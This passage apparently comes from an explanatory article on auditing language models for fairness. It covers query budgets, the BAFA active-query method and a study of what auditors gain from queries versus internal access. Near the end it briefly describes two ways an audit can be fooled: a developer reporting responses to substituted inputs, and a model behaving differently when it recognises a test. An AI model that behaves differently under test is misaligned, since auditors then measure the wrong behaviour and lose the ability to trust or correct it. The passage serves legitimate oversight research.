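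This evidence does not establish the broader claim that evaluation is the main reason models remain unfair. The Qwen example concerns how common stereotypes are in each kind of text. A story can contain more of them than a memo without either measurement being wrong, and a user who asks for a story gets them however the model is evaluated. An auditor who knows which tasks people use a model for can weight the results accordingly, but usually the company holds that information.

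### What outside auditors need

Independent auditors usually have to pay for each query, and the numbers add up. To measure a harmful-stereotype rate of about 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, an auditor would need

n = 1.96² · 0.001 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000 pairs of answers

Some audits need fewer queries if the queries are chosen well. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed BAFA, a method for auditing models that score texts, for example by how toxic a comment is. BAFA measures a model's accuracy for a group by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The fairness gap is the difference in AUC between two groups.

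BAFA starts with a few queries and trains small models to imitate the scores they return. Among the models that fit those scores, it looks for the ones with the largest and smallest fairness gaps. The true gap probably lies between these two values. BAFA then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range most, and repeats the process.

On comments from news sites, the average error fell to 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. Hartmann and colleagues had trained the model in this test to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The reduction was smaller for GPT-4.1 mini, which had to identify people's professions from their biographies. Reaching the same error took 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for ordinary sampling. The true gaps in this test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error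 of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. With an allowed error of 0.05, the difference shrank to 148 queries compared with 212.

BAFA needs texts with known correct answers and measures a gap in accuracy, so it does not apply directly to medical advice or stories. An auditor could adapt it by scoring how often answers contain a given piece of advice, which would require several answers per query, and training a small model to predict which patients' advice depends on their sex. Nobody has shown how much querying this would save.

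The number of queries an auditor can afford may matter more than access to the model's internal calculations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their resources. One task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. Access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

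This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough outputs can measure it without anything else. But the experiment used 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. Language models are far larger, their answers vary from run to run, and access to their token probabilities can save an auditor many samples.

Internal access was much more valuable for checking whether an audit was honest. In another experiment, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no did no better than guessing at detecting this. Seeing either the model's raw score or its internal calculations improved detection. Goyal and colleagues again used small classifiers, but the problem is general. If a company gives auditors a different version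 of its system, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, auditors who send more queries of the same kind will only measure the wrong behaviour more precisely.

Outside auditors also need to know what people ask. OpenAI published the instructions that tell ChatGPT a user's name, so other researchers can repeat the name test on public chats. But they can't tell how well those chats represent ordinary use, and they can't replay private ones. A company could let auditors submit a pair of names and a scoring rule. It would then run the test on a random sample of real conversations and return only the totals. Unless the auditors could inspect the process, they would still have to trust that the company had tested the system the public uses.
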